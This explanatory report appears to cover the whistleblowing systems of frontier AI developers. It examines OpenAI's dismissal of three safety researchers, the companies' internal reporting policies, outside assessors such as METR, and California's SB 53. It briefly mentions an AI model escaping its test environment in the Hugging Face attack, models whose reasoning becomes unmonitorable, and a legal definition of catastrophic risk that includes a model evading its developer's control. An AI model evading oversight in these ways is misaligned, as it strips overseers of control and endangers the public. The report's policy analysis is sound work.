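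The Wall Street Journal first reported the story on 1 October. OpenAI did not name the researchers then, but said three people had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. On 8 October the three published their letter. They denied being the source for The Information and said the article had damaged their work. They wrote that Korbak had followed the policies as they stood, and that Balesni had kept board members and top executives informed. They had also heard a rumour about a leaked board-level memo, which nobody at the company had raised with them.

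Most of the letter is about the people who stayed. If conduct that was normal in September could end a career in October, the three argued, everyone at OpenAI had to guess where the line was. They asked the company to do three things:

- keep its promise to embed outside auditors, and not use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from work with METR;
- stop developments that make models harder to monitor, for as long as safety depends on monitoring;
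- set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

OpenAI replied that it agreed with the recommendations but rejected the account of the dismissals. It called the matter a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), and said it had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI told NPR, whose story KJZZ republished, that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct and did not connect it to METR or the Hugging Face inquiry.

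OpenAI's version differs from what Korbak and Balesni say they heard in their exit meetings. Either the managers left out the main reason, the company added reasons later, or the researchers' accounts are incomplete. A written dismissal letter would have shown which of these happened.

### Gaps on both sides

OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled, who received it or which rule forbade sharing it. It also has not said whether it dismissed or disciplined anyone else its investigators interviewed.

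The researchers have not proved their version either. Outsiders cannot check whether Balesni had the permission he says he had, or compare the copy he gave Greenblatt with the original. He removed the secrets himself, and an honest researcher can misjudge what a rival would find useful. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, but he has produced no document or witness to support this. Balesni has been less sure of the motive. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes his wish that it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia" after a difficult summer.

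Rob Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that the reasons given for the dismissals were probably a pretext because they were weak, differed from person to person and were delivered in simultaneous meetings. The timing proves little, because an employer that thinks three people are sharing secrets will want to dismiss them before any of them can warn the others. An honest investigation might also produce different reasons, since investigators who start with one leak and search several people's phones and mailboxes will often find unrelated breaches.

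An investigation can supply a pretext for dismissal even if it began in good faith. Suppose a company investigates 20 employees and finds that ten have used Signal for work, against its rules. It now has grounds to dismiss all ten. If it dismisses only three, all prominent critics, the rule alone does not explain the choice. OpenAI's investigators did call in other employees, so the company's treatment of any who had the same habits would be better evidence of whether it used a pretext than anything either side has published.

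### October to December

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed others who had talked to safety groups or oversight bodies. They asked the company to promise not to dismiss staff for sharing safety information, and set a deadline of 13 November. No reply from OpenAI is publicly known.

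The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but in November it named METR as one of four organisations that would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Their other fear, that access would be narrower, has more support. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, one of the four, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. OpenAI says assessors can ask to talk to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The arrangement gives staff a clearer rule than Korbak had, but it also lets the company learn which employees wanted to talk.

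By early December, none of the three was known to have sued or complained to a government agency. California sued OpenAI in November, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* attributes the Hugging Face attack to a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI will be able to contest that claim in court. A finding about the culture would not settle why the three lost their jobs.

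### Earlier dismissals

OpenAI had already dismissed two safety researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner was on the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov had moved from that team to work on reasoning. Woo and Palazzolo, who broke the story for The Information, could not establish what the two had leaked. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* adds only that the dismissals followed an internal investigation.

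Aschenbrenner gave his side on a podcast, which thezvi discusses. He had written a document on the safety and security measures that AGI would require, removed what he considered sensitive and sent it to three outside researchers for comments. When he asked what had been confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, which he thought its leaders had already made public. He had also sent board members a memo criticising OpenAI's security. By his account, the company told him that this memo was why it dismissed him rather than just warning him. OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

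In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, who led its product policy team. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and warned that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough, according to *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a press release by the advocacy group Demand Progress that relies on the Wall Street Journal. The company said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false", KFGO reports. The stated reason did not involve confidential information, so a rule about handling secrets would not have helped anyone judge it.

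Other developers face similar accusations. Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, sued the company in California in June 2026. He alleges that it dismissed him in September 2025 for complaining about the safety of its chatbot Grok, shortly before he was due to present his concerns to its leaders (Bloomberg Government, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). A lawsuit gives each side a way to obtain the other's documents.

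The best-known precedent is at Google. Timnit Gebru, who led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, co-wrote a paper in 2020 on the dangers of large language models. Managers asked her to withdraw it or remove Google employees' names from it. She set conditions for staying, and in December Google said it had accepted her resignation, but she said it had fired her. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest. Mitchell then searched her work messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and dismissed her in February for moving confidential files and other employees' private data out of its systems. Even if Google was right about the files, it may have investigated Mitchell because she was defending a colleague.

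In each of these cases the employee had objected to something and the employer gave a different reason for the dismissal. That pattern is suspicious, but it may partly reflect which dismissals make the news, since few reporters notice when a company dismisses a safety researcher who never complained.

### Why one dismissal can silence many

Colleagues of a dismissed researcher cannot read the investigators' file. They know that the researcher dissented and lost their job, and they know roughly what their employer is like. They can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, to work out how much they should infer from this.

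Suppose an employee thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the company retaliates against dissenters. A retaliating company dismisses any given dissenter with probability 10 per cent, and other companies do so with probability 1 per cent, for unrelated reasons. After one dismissal, the employee should believe

**P(retaliates, given the dismissal) = (0.20 × 0.10) ÷ (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.01) = 0.020 ÷ 0.028 ≈ 0.71**

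Suppose 1,000 companies each have one dissenter. Two hundred of the companies retaliate, and together they dismiss 20 dissenters. The other 800 dismiss eight. Of the 28 dismissed dissenters, 20, or 71 per cent, worked for a company that retaliates. The employee reaches this figure without learning anything about the evidence against the colleague.

The employee's own risk of losing their job for dissenting also rises, from 2.8 per cent before the dismissal to about 7.4 per cent afterwards (0.71 × 0.10 + 0.29 × 0.01). An employee who would lose $4 million if dismissed and expects a benefit of $250,000 from speaking would have spoken before, when the expected cost was $112,000, but not now that it is about $297,000. The same arithmetic applies to everyone who hears about the case, including staff at other companies who suspect that their own employer is no different.

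The result depends heavily on how often a company that never retaliates would still dismiss dissenters. Safety staff who work with outside evaluators are more exposed to leak investigations than most engineers, because talking to outsiders is part of their job. If a non-retaliating company would dismiss such staff 5 per cent of the time, one dismissal raises the probability that the company retaliates from 20 per cent to only 33 per cent. The relevant rate for the October case is the one for people with jobs like Korbak's.

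The three dismissals would push the employee's belief above 99 per cent if they were independent. But all three came out of a single investigation, so any error in it may have affected all of them. An earlier and separate case counts for more. An employee who had already reached 71 per cent because of Aschenbrenner's case, and who treated the October dismissals as one further independent event, would arrive at 96 per cent.

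Reassuring staff takes much longer than alarming them. Each dissenter who speaks up and keeps their job is only weak evidence in the company's favour, since even the retaliating company in the example keeps 90 per cent of its dissenters. About 24 would have to speak up and keep their jobs to offset one dismissal. OpenAI has something like this record, because hundreds of its staff signed that summer's petition for slower development and it is not known to have dismissed anyone else over it. But signing alongside hundreds of others is less risky than objecting alone, so each signature is weaker evidence of how OpenAI treats a lone critic.

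There is little direct evidence of a chilling effect at OpenAI. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders, and Wang feared that staff would not tell the auditors what was really going on. Both have an interest in the claim, and frightened employees rarely say in public that they are afraid. Zvi Mowshowitz noticed that no current employees commented publicly on the dismissals. They might have been afraid, following a company instruction, or unsure who was right.

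Dismissals over leaks can silence people whom the company never meant to silence. Even if OpenAI had excellent grounds, its other researchers saw three prominent safety advocates dismissed in one afternoon, and many of them will draw the same conclusion they would have drawn from a purge.

### The case for investigating, and for saying little

Leaks can damage safety work as well as profits. Korbak and Balesni wanted companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning nobody can read. Korbak and colleagues write that an article reporting that one company had gained power from such a design undermined this effort. Such a report gives every other company a reason to copy the design. A company that shared their aim would have had reason to look for the source of the leak.

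Outside scrutiny also depends on confidentiality. If details of a model's design leak through an assessor, the company will show the next assessor less, and managers who opposed access will be vindicated. Anthropic has promised METR access like an employee's but does not let its staff share model architectures with METR, because it considers that information likely to leak. OpenAI was therefore protecting a kind of secret that Anthropic, which has a more cautious reputation, also withholds.

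The company may have had other security worries. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) links the dismissals to the earlier arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. The Wall Street Journal's much longer account mentions no such arrest, so the Free Press Journal's claim deserves little weight.

Companies have legitimate reasons to stay quiet after a dismissal. An employer that publicly accuses a former employee of leaking risks a defamation suit if it cannot prove the claim, and Californian courts recognise a right to privacy in personnel files. A detailed explanation might also name colleagues who gave evidence, show future leakers how investigators traced this one, or repeat the secret. Many employers therefore refuse to discuss any dismissal, even when they are clearly in the right. Because honest and retaliating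 companies both stay silent, silence is weak evidence for either, and Bayesian updating leaves the employee's belief close to 71 per cent.

OpenAI did comment publicly, though, saying that the three had repeatedly breached its trust but not how. This put their reputations at risk and gave them nothing specific to rebut. Privacy is a poor reason for withholding an explanation from the person concerned. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to the three directly, and none of the objections about colleagues or methods would prevent a careful letter that named the rule, the date and the kind of information.

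Lawyers may still advise against such a letter, because it would become evidence in any lawsuit. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI told Aschenbrenner explicitly why it dismissed him, and that this made the company look worse once he repeated the explanation. A company could conclude from this that it should avoid dismissals on weak grounds, or that it should stop explaining them.

### Telling a breach from a pretext

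Outsiders need evidence that an honest company can produce more easily than a retaliating one. General statements of support don't provide it. Mowshowitz makes this point about OpenAI's agreement with the letter, since the company would have endorsed open dialogue and outside auditing whether or not it meant to honour them. A denial of retaliation is no more informative, because both kinds of company would issue one.

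Written reasons work better, especially when the employer gives them at the time of dismissal. They fix the accusation, so the company cannot later replace it with a stronger one, and they let the employee answer it. If OpenAI had given Wang a written list of each time she opened the executive's email, she could have disputed or accepted it. Her account and the company's claim of repeated violations would then have referred to the same events. Reasons given at the time can still be dishonest, but the dishonesty is easier to detect.

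Rules fixed in advance matter because a company that writes them afterwards can find a breach in almost anyone's records. Anthropic's arrangement with METR includes a usable rule, that staff should share information except in named categories. An employee who reveals an architecture under that rule knows they have broken it, and so do their colleagues. OpenAI's position in the summer was less clear, by the researchers' account. A ban on Signal would be much stronger grounds for dismissal if staff had received it before the inquiry began, and if OpenAI had enforced it against people who never criticised the company.

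An independent reviewer could judge evidence that the company cannot publish, and the public report could be a page long. The reviewer would need the investigation file, the researchers' account and the records of comparable staff, and would need to find out who proposed the dismissals and whether those managers had been arguing with the three researchers about monitoring. Suppose a reviewer would uphold the dismissal in 80 per cent of cases at an honest company, and in 10 per cent at a retaliating one where managers had hidden the motive well. A finding for the company would then lower the employee's belief that it retaliated from 71 per cent to about 24 per cent, close to where it started.

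The three addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. These bodies could commission such a review, but none has announced one. A reviewer chosen and instructed by executives would persuade few people, and staff would need a way to give evidence without their managers finding out. In OpenAI's last prominent inquiry, the company had outside investigators examine the board's 2023 attempt to remove Altman, but employees had no confidential way to give them information, according to Washington Post reporting cited in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

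## Reporting a concern inside the company

Most people who take a concern to the authorities try their employer first. About three-quarters of those who won awards from the SEC's whistleblower programme had first raised the matter internally, according to *AI Companies* by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a German non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies. An internal report does not breach a confidentiality agreement. Californian law now requires large developers to offer staff an anonymous channel.

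In the decision rule, an internal report should have a low q, but it often has a low d too, because fixing the problem takes several steps. Someone has to file the report under the right heading, someone who understands it has to examine it, the finding has to reach a person with the power to act, and that person has to act. If each step works 80 per cent of the time, the whole sequence works about 41 per cent of the time. If one step works only 20 per cent of the time, the figure drops to about 10 per cent, and improving the other three steps cannot raise it above 20 per cent.

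OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) gives the fullest public account of these steps at a frontier developer. Suppose an evaluator at OpenAI believes that a team cut short the biological testing of a new model to meet a launch date, and wants someone other than the team's managers to look into it.

### Filing the report

The policy covers everyone who works for OpenAI, including interns, contractors and agents. It protects former employees only through an appendix for the European Union, so it would not cover an evaluator who resigned in San Francisco.

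OpenAI's response depends on how the evaluator describes the problem. The company treats an intentional breach of its AI policies as misconduct, alongside fraud and harassment. Almost any other worry about harm from its models, including one about a failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, counts as an "AI safety concern". Only misconduct leads to an investigation. The evaluator knows that the testing was short but probably does not know whether anyone meant to break a rule, so an honest description may not lead to an investigation.

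The list of misconduct also includes disclosing information to third parties without authorisation and using unapproved communication channels. Using Signal was one of the grounds for the October dismissals. The policy does not name the app, but it had given staff some written warning since January.

Anthropic has published a narrower policy that covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's rules on which safeguards its models need as they become more capable. It handles other lawbreaking and misconduct under policies it has not made public (AIWI, *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy*, 2025). The company also runs an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a forum where staff can suggest safety improvements.

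Under Anthropic's policy, the evaluator would have a case if the RSP required the tests that the team cut. But the company writes the RSP and can loosen it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine developers by a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, criticises Anthropic because the RSP's third version retreats from its pledge to pause development. Employees cannot report a breach of a promise that the company has withdrawn. Since February 2026, staff who are unsure have been able to ask informally whether something might breach the RSP, which takes less courage than making an accusation.

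### Staying anonymous

In April 2024, OpenAI opened its Integrity Line, which takes anonymous reports at any hour. The company says it has no access to data that would identify an anonymous user, and its staff can ask the reporter questions through the line without learning who they are. Anthropic uses NAVEX, an outside supplier of reporting systems.

These systems can hide a name, but the content of a safety report may reveal who wrote it. Suppose five people knew that the team had cut the test short. A manager who reads the report can start by giving each of them a one in five chance of having written it. If one of the five had objected in a meeting, and the manager thinks this person was eight times as likely to report as each of the others, the chance rises to 8 ÷ (8 + 4), or two in three. The evaluator can leave out details so that more people could plausibly have written the report,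 but OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a vague report.

If a reporter's identity comes out, the main protection the channel itself offers is the company's promise not to retaliate. OpenAI excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation. That is reasonable, since a report should not shield someone from an ordinary appraisal, but it also gives a resentful manager a way to justify a bad one. AIWI's survey of insiders suggests that some expect this kind of treatment, with one anticipating "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken part in whistleblowing training. Surveys like this tend to attract people who already distrust their employer, so they are better evidence of what employees fear than of how many fear it.

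AIWI also cites a finding that 95 per cent of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had reported internally first. The figure is high partly because most whistleblowers report internally first. But suppose that 750 of 1,000 whistleblowers told their employer first, and that 100 of the 1,000 suffered retaliation, including 95 of the 750. The retaliation rate would then be 12.7 per cent for those who reported internally first and 2 per cent for the others. The comparison is rough, because the three-quarters figure describes only people who won awards. A large gap is still plausible, since a company cannot punish someone for a complaint it does not know about.

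### Who investigates, and what they decide

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two working days. It checks for conflicts of interest and then assigns the case to an investigation team, usually from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security. The investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and discusses the findings with colleagues such as HR, then agrees the outcome with "the appropriate manager", who may have an interest in a mild one. Staff can also report misconduct to Global Security Investigations. Hindustan Times names this team as the one that questioned the three researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed, so some employees may hesitate to confide in it.

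The evaluator's report would probably go to Compliance as a safety concern instead. Compliance staff and subject experts would then ask whether the right people had made the decision with enough information. They could close the matter or take it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. The evaluator thinks the testing was too short, but Compliance may reply that the people entitled to decide knew how short it was.

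OpenAI has a sensible reason for limiting the review. Compliance staff are not biologists, and if they could reverse technical decisions, anyone who lost an argument about a launch would have a reason to reopen it with them. The review can catch the common problem of bad news not reaching the person in charge, but it does not help when that person heard the news and went ahead anyway.

At Anthropic, reports of RSP breaches go to the Responsible Scaling Officer. When AIWI described the system in December 2025, the officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. Few people could understand such a report better, but the officer is also responsible for making the RSP work, so a serious breach may be partly the officer's own failure.

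A company's legal department has a different conflict of interest, because its lawyers must act for the company and not for the person reporting. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI therefore welcomes the central role that OpenAI gave Compliance in its latest revision of the policy. AIWI adds that the policy leaves unclear how independent Compliance is of the lawyers and executives.

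### Feedback, and complaints about executives

Under its misconduct procedure, OpenAI promises an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. Under the same procedure, staff may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after some kinds of investigation close to ask about retaliation. For a safety concern, Compliance promises only to tell the reporter when the review has ended. It sets no deadline, so the model could be on sale by then. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI full marks for prompt acknowledgement and feedback, which is right for a harassment complaint but too generous for an evaluator's safety concern.

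OpenAI's policy gives no right of appeal to an evaluator who disagrees with the result. The index gave marks for an appeal process only to Google, which received half of those available.

Suppose the head of research personally ordered the shorter test. OpenAI's conflict check should keep the case away from that person's staff, and the company may notify the board's Audit Committee if the allegation is serious. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that staff can also report to a board member or committee, but its published list of contacts for staff includes no one on the board, so in practice Compliance would largely decide what the directors hear.

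Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a report about the Responsible Scaling Officer went to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, who is a co-founder and the chief executive's sister. It would be awkward for her to receive a complaint about him or a fellow founder. Anthropic gets no marks in the index for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives. Meta has been drafting rules for AI risks under which every report would reach its Chief AI Officer, even though the report might well be about his own decisions.

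Each company could reduce the problem by having the outside firm that runs its reporting line send a copy of any complaint about an executive directly to an independent director. The director would still need someone to explain the technical question, but the accused executive could not stop the complaint from reaching the director.

### How the companies compare

Google, Meta and xAI do not publish their whistleblowing policies. Their rows in the table are based on the companies' answers to the Future of Life Institute and the marks it gave them. "Not credited" means the institute gave no marks for that feature.

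| Company | What it publishes | AI safety reports it covers | Anonymity | Former staff and contractors | Complaints about executives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | Almost any risk of harm from its models | Anonymous, with replies | Contractors; former staff only in the EU | Compliance may inform a board committee |
| Anthropic | RSP policy only | Breaches of the RSP | Anonymous, with replies | Nearly all groups | The president, if the report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer |
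| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | Breaches of its safety framework, poor risk management | Anonymous exchange with investigators not credited | Both | Separate channel |
| Meta | Code of conduct, harassment policy | As Google DeepMind | Anonymous reports planned for AI risks | Both | Not credited |
| xAI | No policy | Not credited | Anonymous exchange with investigators not credited | Neither | Not credited |

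xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that its policy applied only to xAI employees. Among the other developers in the index, DeepSeek and Z.ai publish no policy at all.

None of the companies in the table regularly publishes statistics about reports. Microsoft, which the index does not grade, does so every year, as do large companies in other industries such as Volkswagen and Siemens. Microsoft's company-wide totals would show little about how it handles a warning about an AI model, but they would at least show whether staff use the reporting system.

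### Outside gradings

The Future of Life Institute scored each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, taken mainly from an international standard, guidelines by the International Chamber of Commerce and the EU's whistleblowing directive. The criteria fall into five equally weighted groups, which cover reporting channels, protection, investigation, oversight of the system and AI safety. In July 2026 Anthropic scored 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0.

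The order of the top three means little. Google came second even though outsiders cannot read its policy, because the institute accepted its survey answers as evidence. A Dutch comparison of more than 70 companies, which AIWI cites, put Google among the bottom three. OpenAI received no marks for letting investigators correspond with an anonymous reporter, although its policy describes this. Full marks here would raise its average to about 5.6, almost level with Anthropic. The institute also gave OpenAI ten out of ten for its channel for complaints about executives, but AIWI lists the lack of a separate process for such complaints as a gap in the policy.

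Other results depend less on any single mark. No company scored any points for measuring whether its reporting system works, having outsiders certify it, or monitoring for retaliation for a year after a case closes.

A company can also have a good policy and still treat critics with hostility. Meta scored nearly as well as OpenAI, but the institute judged that the company undermined its own policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Meta, published a memoir about her time there, and an emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting it, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. The institute also asked seven experts to grade each company's overall governance, using four indicators, three of which concerned whistleblowing. They gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The grades use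 evidence only up to 3 June, so they do not reflect OpenAI's October dismissals.

AIWI rates companies more simply, by how much they disclose. At Level 0, a company discloses that it has a whistleblowing policy. At Level 1, it publishes the policy, including who can report, how it investigates and what protection it offers. At Level 2, it publishes evidence of results, such as the number of reports, the share that were anonymous, complaints of retaliation and the satisfaction of those who reported.

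When AIWI began its campaign in July 2025, with more than 35 signatories, OpenAI was the only one of six developers that had published its whistleblowing policy. Anthropic published a partial policy in December, but Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral had still not published theirs. No developer has reached Level 2, although 54 per cent of companies in a Dutch study publish some whistleblowing statistics. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that one developer, which AIWI has not named, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

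Publishing a policy seems to encourage improvement. AIWI sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on its original three-page policy and found that the 13-page revision of January 2026 at least partly met eight of them. OpenAI said it had started the revision before the recommendations arrived, so they may account for only some of the changes.

### Why more reports may be a good sign

A company that publishes how many internal reports it receives risks looking worse than one that hides the number, since 40 reports sound more alarming than four. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch's 2020 study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies found that companies with more reports had fewer government fines and material lawsuits, and that the sums involved were smaller. The reports came from NAVEX, the supplier that Anthropic uses. AIWI cites this finding in its case for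 publication.

The number of reports depends on how many problems a company has and how willing its staff are to report them. Suppose two companies each have 50 problems. At one, staff report 60 per cent of them, so managers hear of 30 and miss 20. At the other, staff report 10 per cent, so managers hear of five and miss 45. The second company looks better if judged by its number of reports, but it has more than twice as many hidden problems, any of which could lead to a court case.

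The study shows a correlation that good management could explain, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. The outcomes it uses, fines and lawsuits, are also an imperfect measure of AI safety, since they seldom follow from conduct that is dangerous but lawful. Still, the finding gives a developer's board reason to worry if a safety team files no reports for a year.

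A target for the number of reports would be easy to meet with trivial ones. The share of reporters who give their names is harder to manipulate and indicates how much staff trust the system. Anthropic has committed to monitoring its RSP channel and to reviewing it internally and externally, so it may already collect such figures. It has given METR some information about how much staff use the channel, but only informally.

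### Taking a concern to an assessor

Anthropic's staff can also take a concern to METR, which has had access much like an employee's since October 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish its conclusions after examining material that the company cannot make public.

Six METR staff received Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic may remove customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR may say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch. Other assessors have fewer rights.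 SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. An Anthropic evaluator could therefore describe the shortened test to people who understand it, do not report to the manager responsible, and can publish their conclusions. This should raise d well above its level in an internal review. But METR cannot order Anthropic to repeat the test, and six people cannot follow up every concern from thousands of employees.

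The excluded categories would also prevent an employee who fears that a new architecture will make a model's reasoning unreadable from explaining the design to METR, even though the warning would be about that design. If company lawyers run the inquiry into a report, Anthropic might be able to keep their findings out of METR's publication under legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers. Privilege would not usually cover the underlying facts, so METR could still look at the test records.

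Employees at OpenAI have less freedom to approach an assessor. Its policy protects reports to outside authorities such as regulators, law enforcement agencies and Congress, and METR is not one of them. Sharing confidential information with any other third party without permission is misconduct. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and Google full marks for protecting staff who report AI risks to outside safety bodies, and gave OpenAI and Meta no marks. OpenAI also left one box unticked in the institute's survey, the one for reports that the company had misled regulators, evaluators or the public about its models. Such a report might still count as a safety concern, but an employee who reported a colleague for misleading METR would have to rely on that interpretation.

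In October OpenAI described a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. Redactions do not always distort a report, and METR had said that OpenAI's changes to an earlier review did not alter its conclusions. But if an employee raised a concern during such a project and the published version omitted it, the employee could not tell from that version whether METR had dismissed the concern or OpenAI had removed it.

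Staff who mainly want to know whether they are right have a less risky option. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders put questions anonymously to independent experts without revealing confidential information. The insider and AIWI choose the experts together. The evaluator could ask how long a competent biological test of a large model normally takes, and drop the matter if the answer was four days.

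## Legal protection for reporting to the authorities

An evaluator who cannot resolve a concern inside the company can take it to a government official. Whether the law protects their job depends largely on where they work, because the United States has no single whistleblower statute for private companies and states differ in which reports they protect. Someone at a frontier developer needs to know which workers a law covers, what they may report and to whom, what a court can award, and which side has to prove why the company acted.

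In the decision rule, a good statute lowers q and L, but it raises d only if the official who receives the report can act on it.

### California's two statutes

OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, so California's rules probably cover more safety researchers than any other state's. The older of its two statutes, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in every industry who have reasonable cause to believe their employer has broken the law and report it to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, notes that section 1102.5 does not cover contractors or warnings about dangers that are lawful. In a separate commentary, LawAI argued that a new law for AI employees would be largely redundant unless it covered such dangers.

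California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has covered some of them since 1 January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), forbids frontier developers to retaliate against a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These employees may report a breach of the new law, or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public that results from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident in which it does one of the following:

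- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The threshold depends on the size of the accident, not its likelihood. A one in 1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths, which is ten expected deaths, could qualify, while a near certainty of 40 deaths would not. The first would qualify only if a court considered the risk "material", a term the law does not define. LawAI adds that a model could threaten hundreds of people at different times and places without causing a single incident, and that an attack directed by a person falls outside the definition however large it is. A fall in the company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion.

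The researcher needs only reasonable cause for the belief, even if it turns out to be wrong. But someone who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in would have had to argue that a model able to escape its test environment could go on to do far more damage than the break-in caused.

It is also unclear who counts as a covered employee. On a narrow reading, only staff who work on catastrophic risk do. LawAI thinks most people whose work touches AI safety are likely to qualify, and that a broad reading would include security engineers, because the theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.) A product engineer who comes across an alarming test result may have no protection for reporting it.

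Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a breach of SB 53, because it covers reports of lawbreaking. This protection may help more people than the provision on catastrophic risk. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who learns that the company skipped a step in its framework can therefore report a breach of law. The state can fine the company up to $1 million for each violation.

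### The anonymous channel and the late amendments

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give covered employees a reasonable way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must send monthly updates to the employee who reported, and share the reports and its responses every quarter with officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. OpenAI's published policy sets no deadline for reviewing a safety concern, but the company must still send monthly updates on reports covered by the law. Under the quarterly rule, those reports must also go beyond Compliance to the board. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits the law for this channel and for requiring companies to tell staff their rights.

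An employee acting in good faith may use the reporting channel, but the ban on retaliation protects only those with reasonable cause to believe their report. LawAI notes that a person with an honest but poorly founded worry could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under the new provision if the company punished them. The law does not forbid companies from trying to identify who wrote a report.

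According to the San Francisco Public Press, earlier drafts of SB 53 covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, but amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 narrowed that group. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, said companies worried about insiders revealing proprietary information. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, said he could not recall the details of the late changes, and his office would not name the people involved. His staff acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade group, and said Anthropic gave "technical assistance". These statements do not establish who asked for which amendment.

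Covered employees may report a danger that has not yet materialised, or a breach of the Act that has hurt nobody. The newspaper therefore overstates the Act's limits when it reports that, except for a predicted catastrophe, the law protects employees only after a safety problem has killed or injured someone. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" do require harm, but the term only helps to define which employees are covered. The Act can fairly be criticised for requiring the predicted danger to be enormous. American aviation, motor vehicle and rail workers can report any safety hazard, and the laws that protect them also cover contractors.

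### Who has to prove what

A company accused of retaliation almost always gives another reason for the dismissal, as OpenAI did in October 2026. If both the report and the company's stated reason may have contributed, the outcome depends on the rules of proof.

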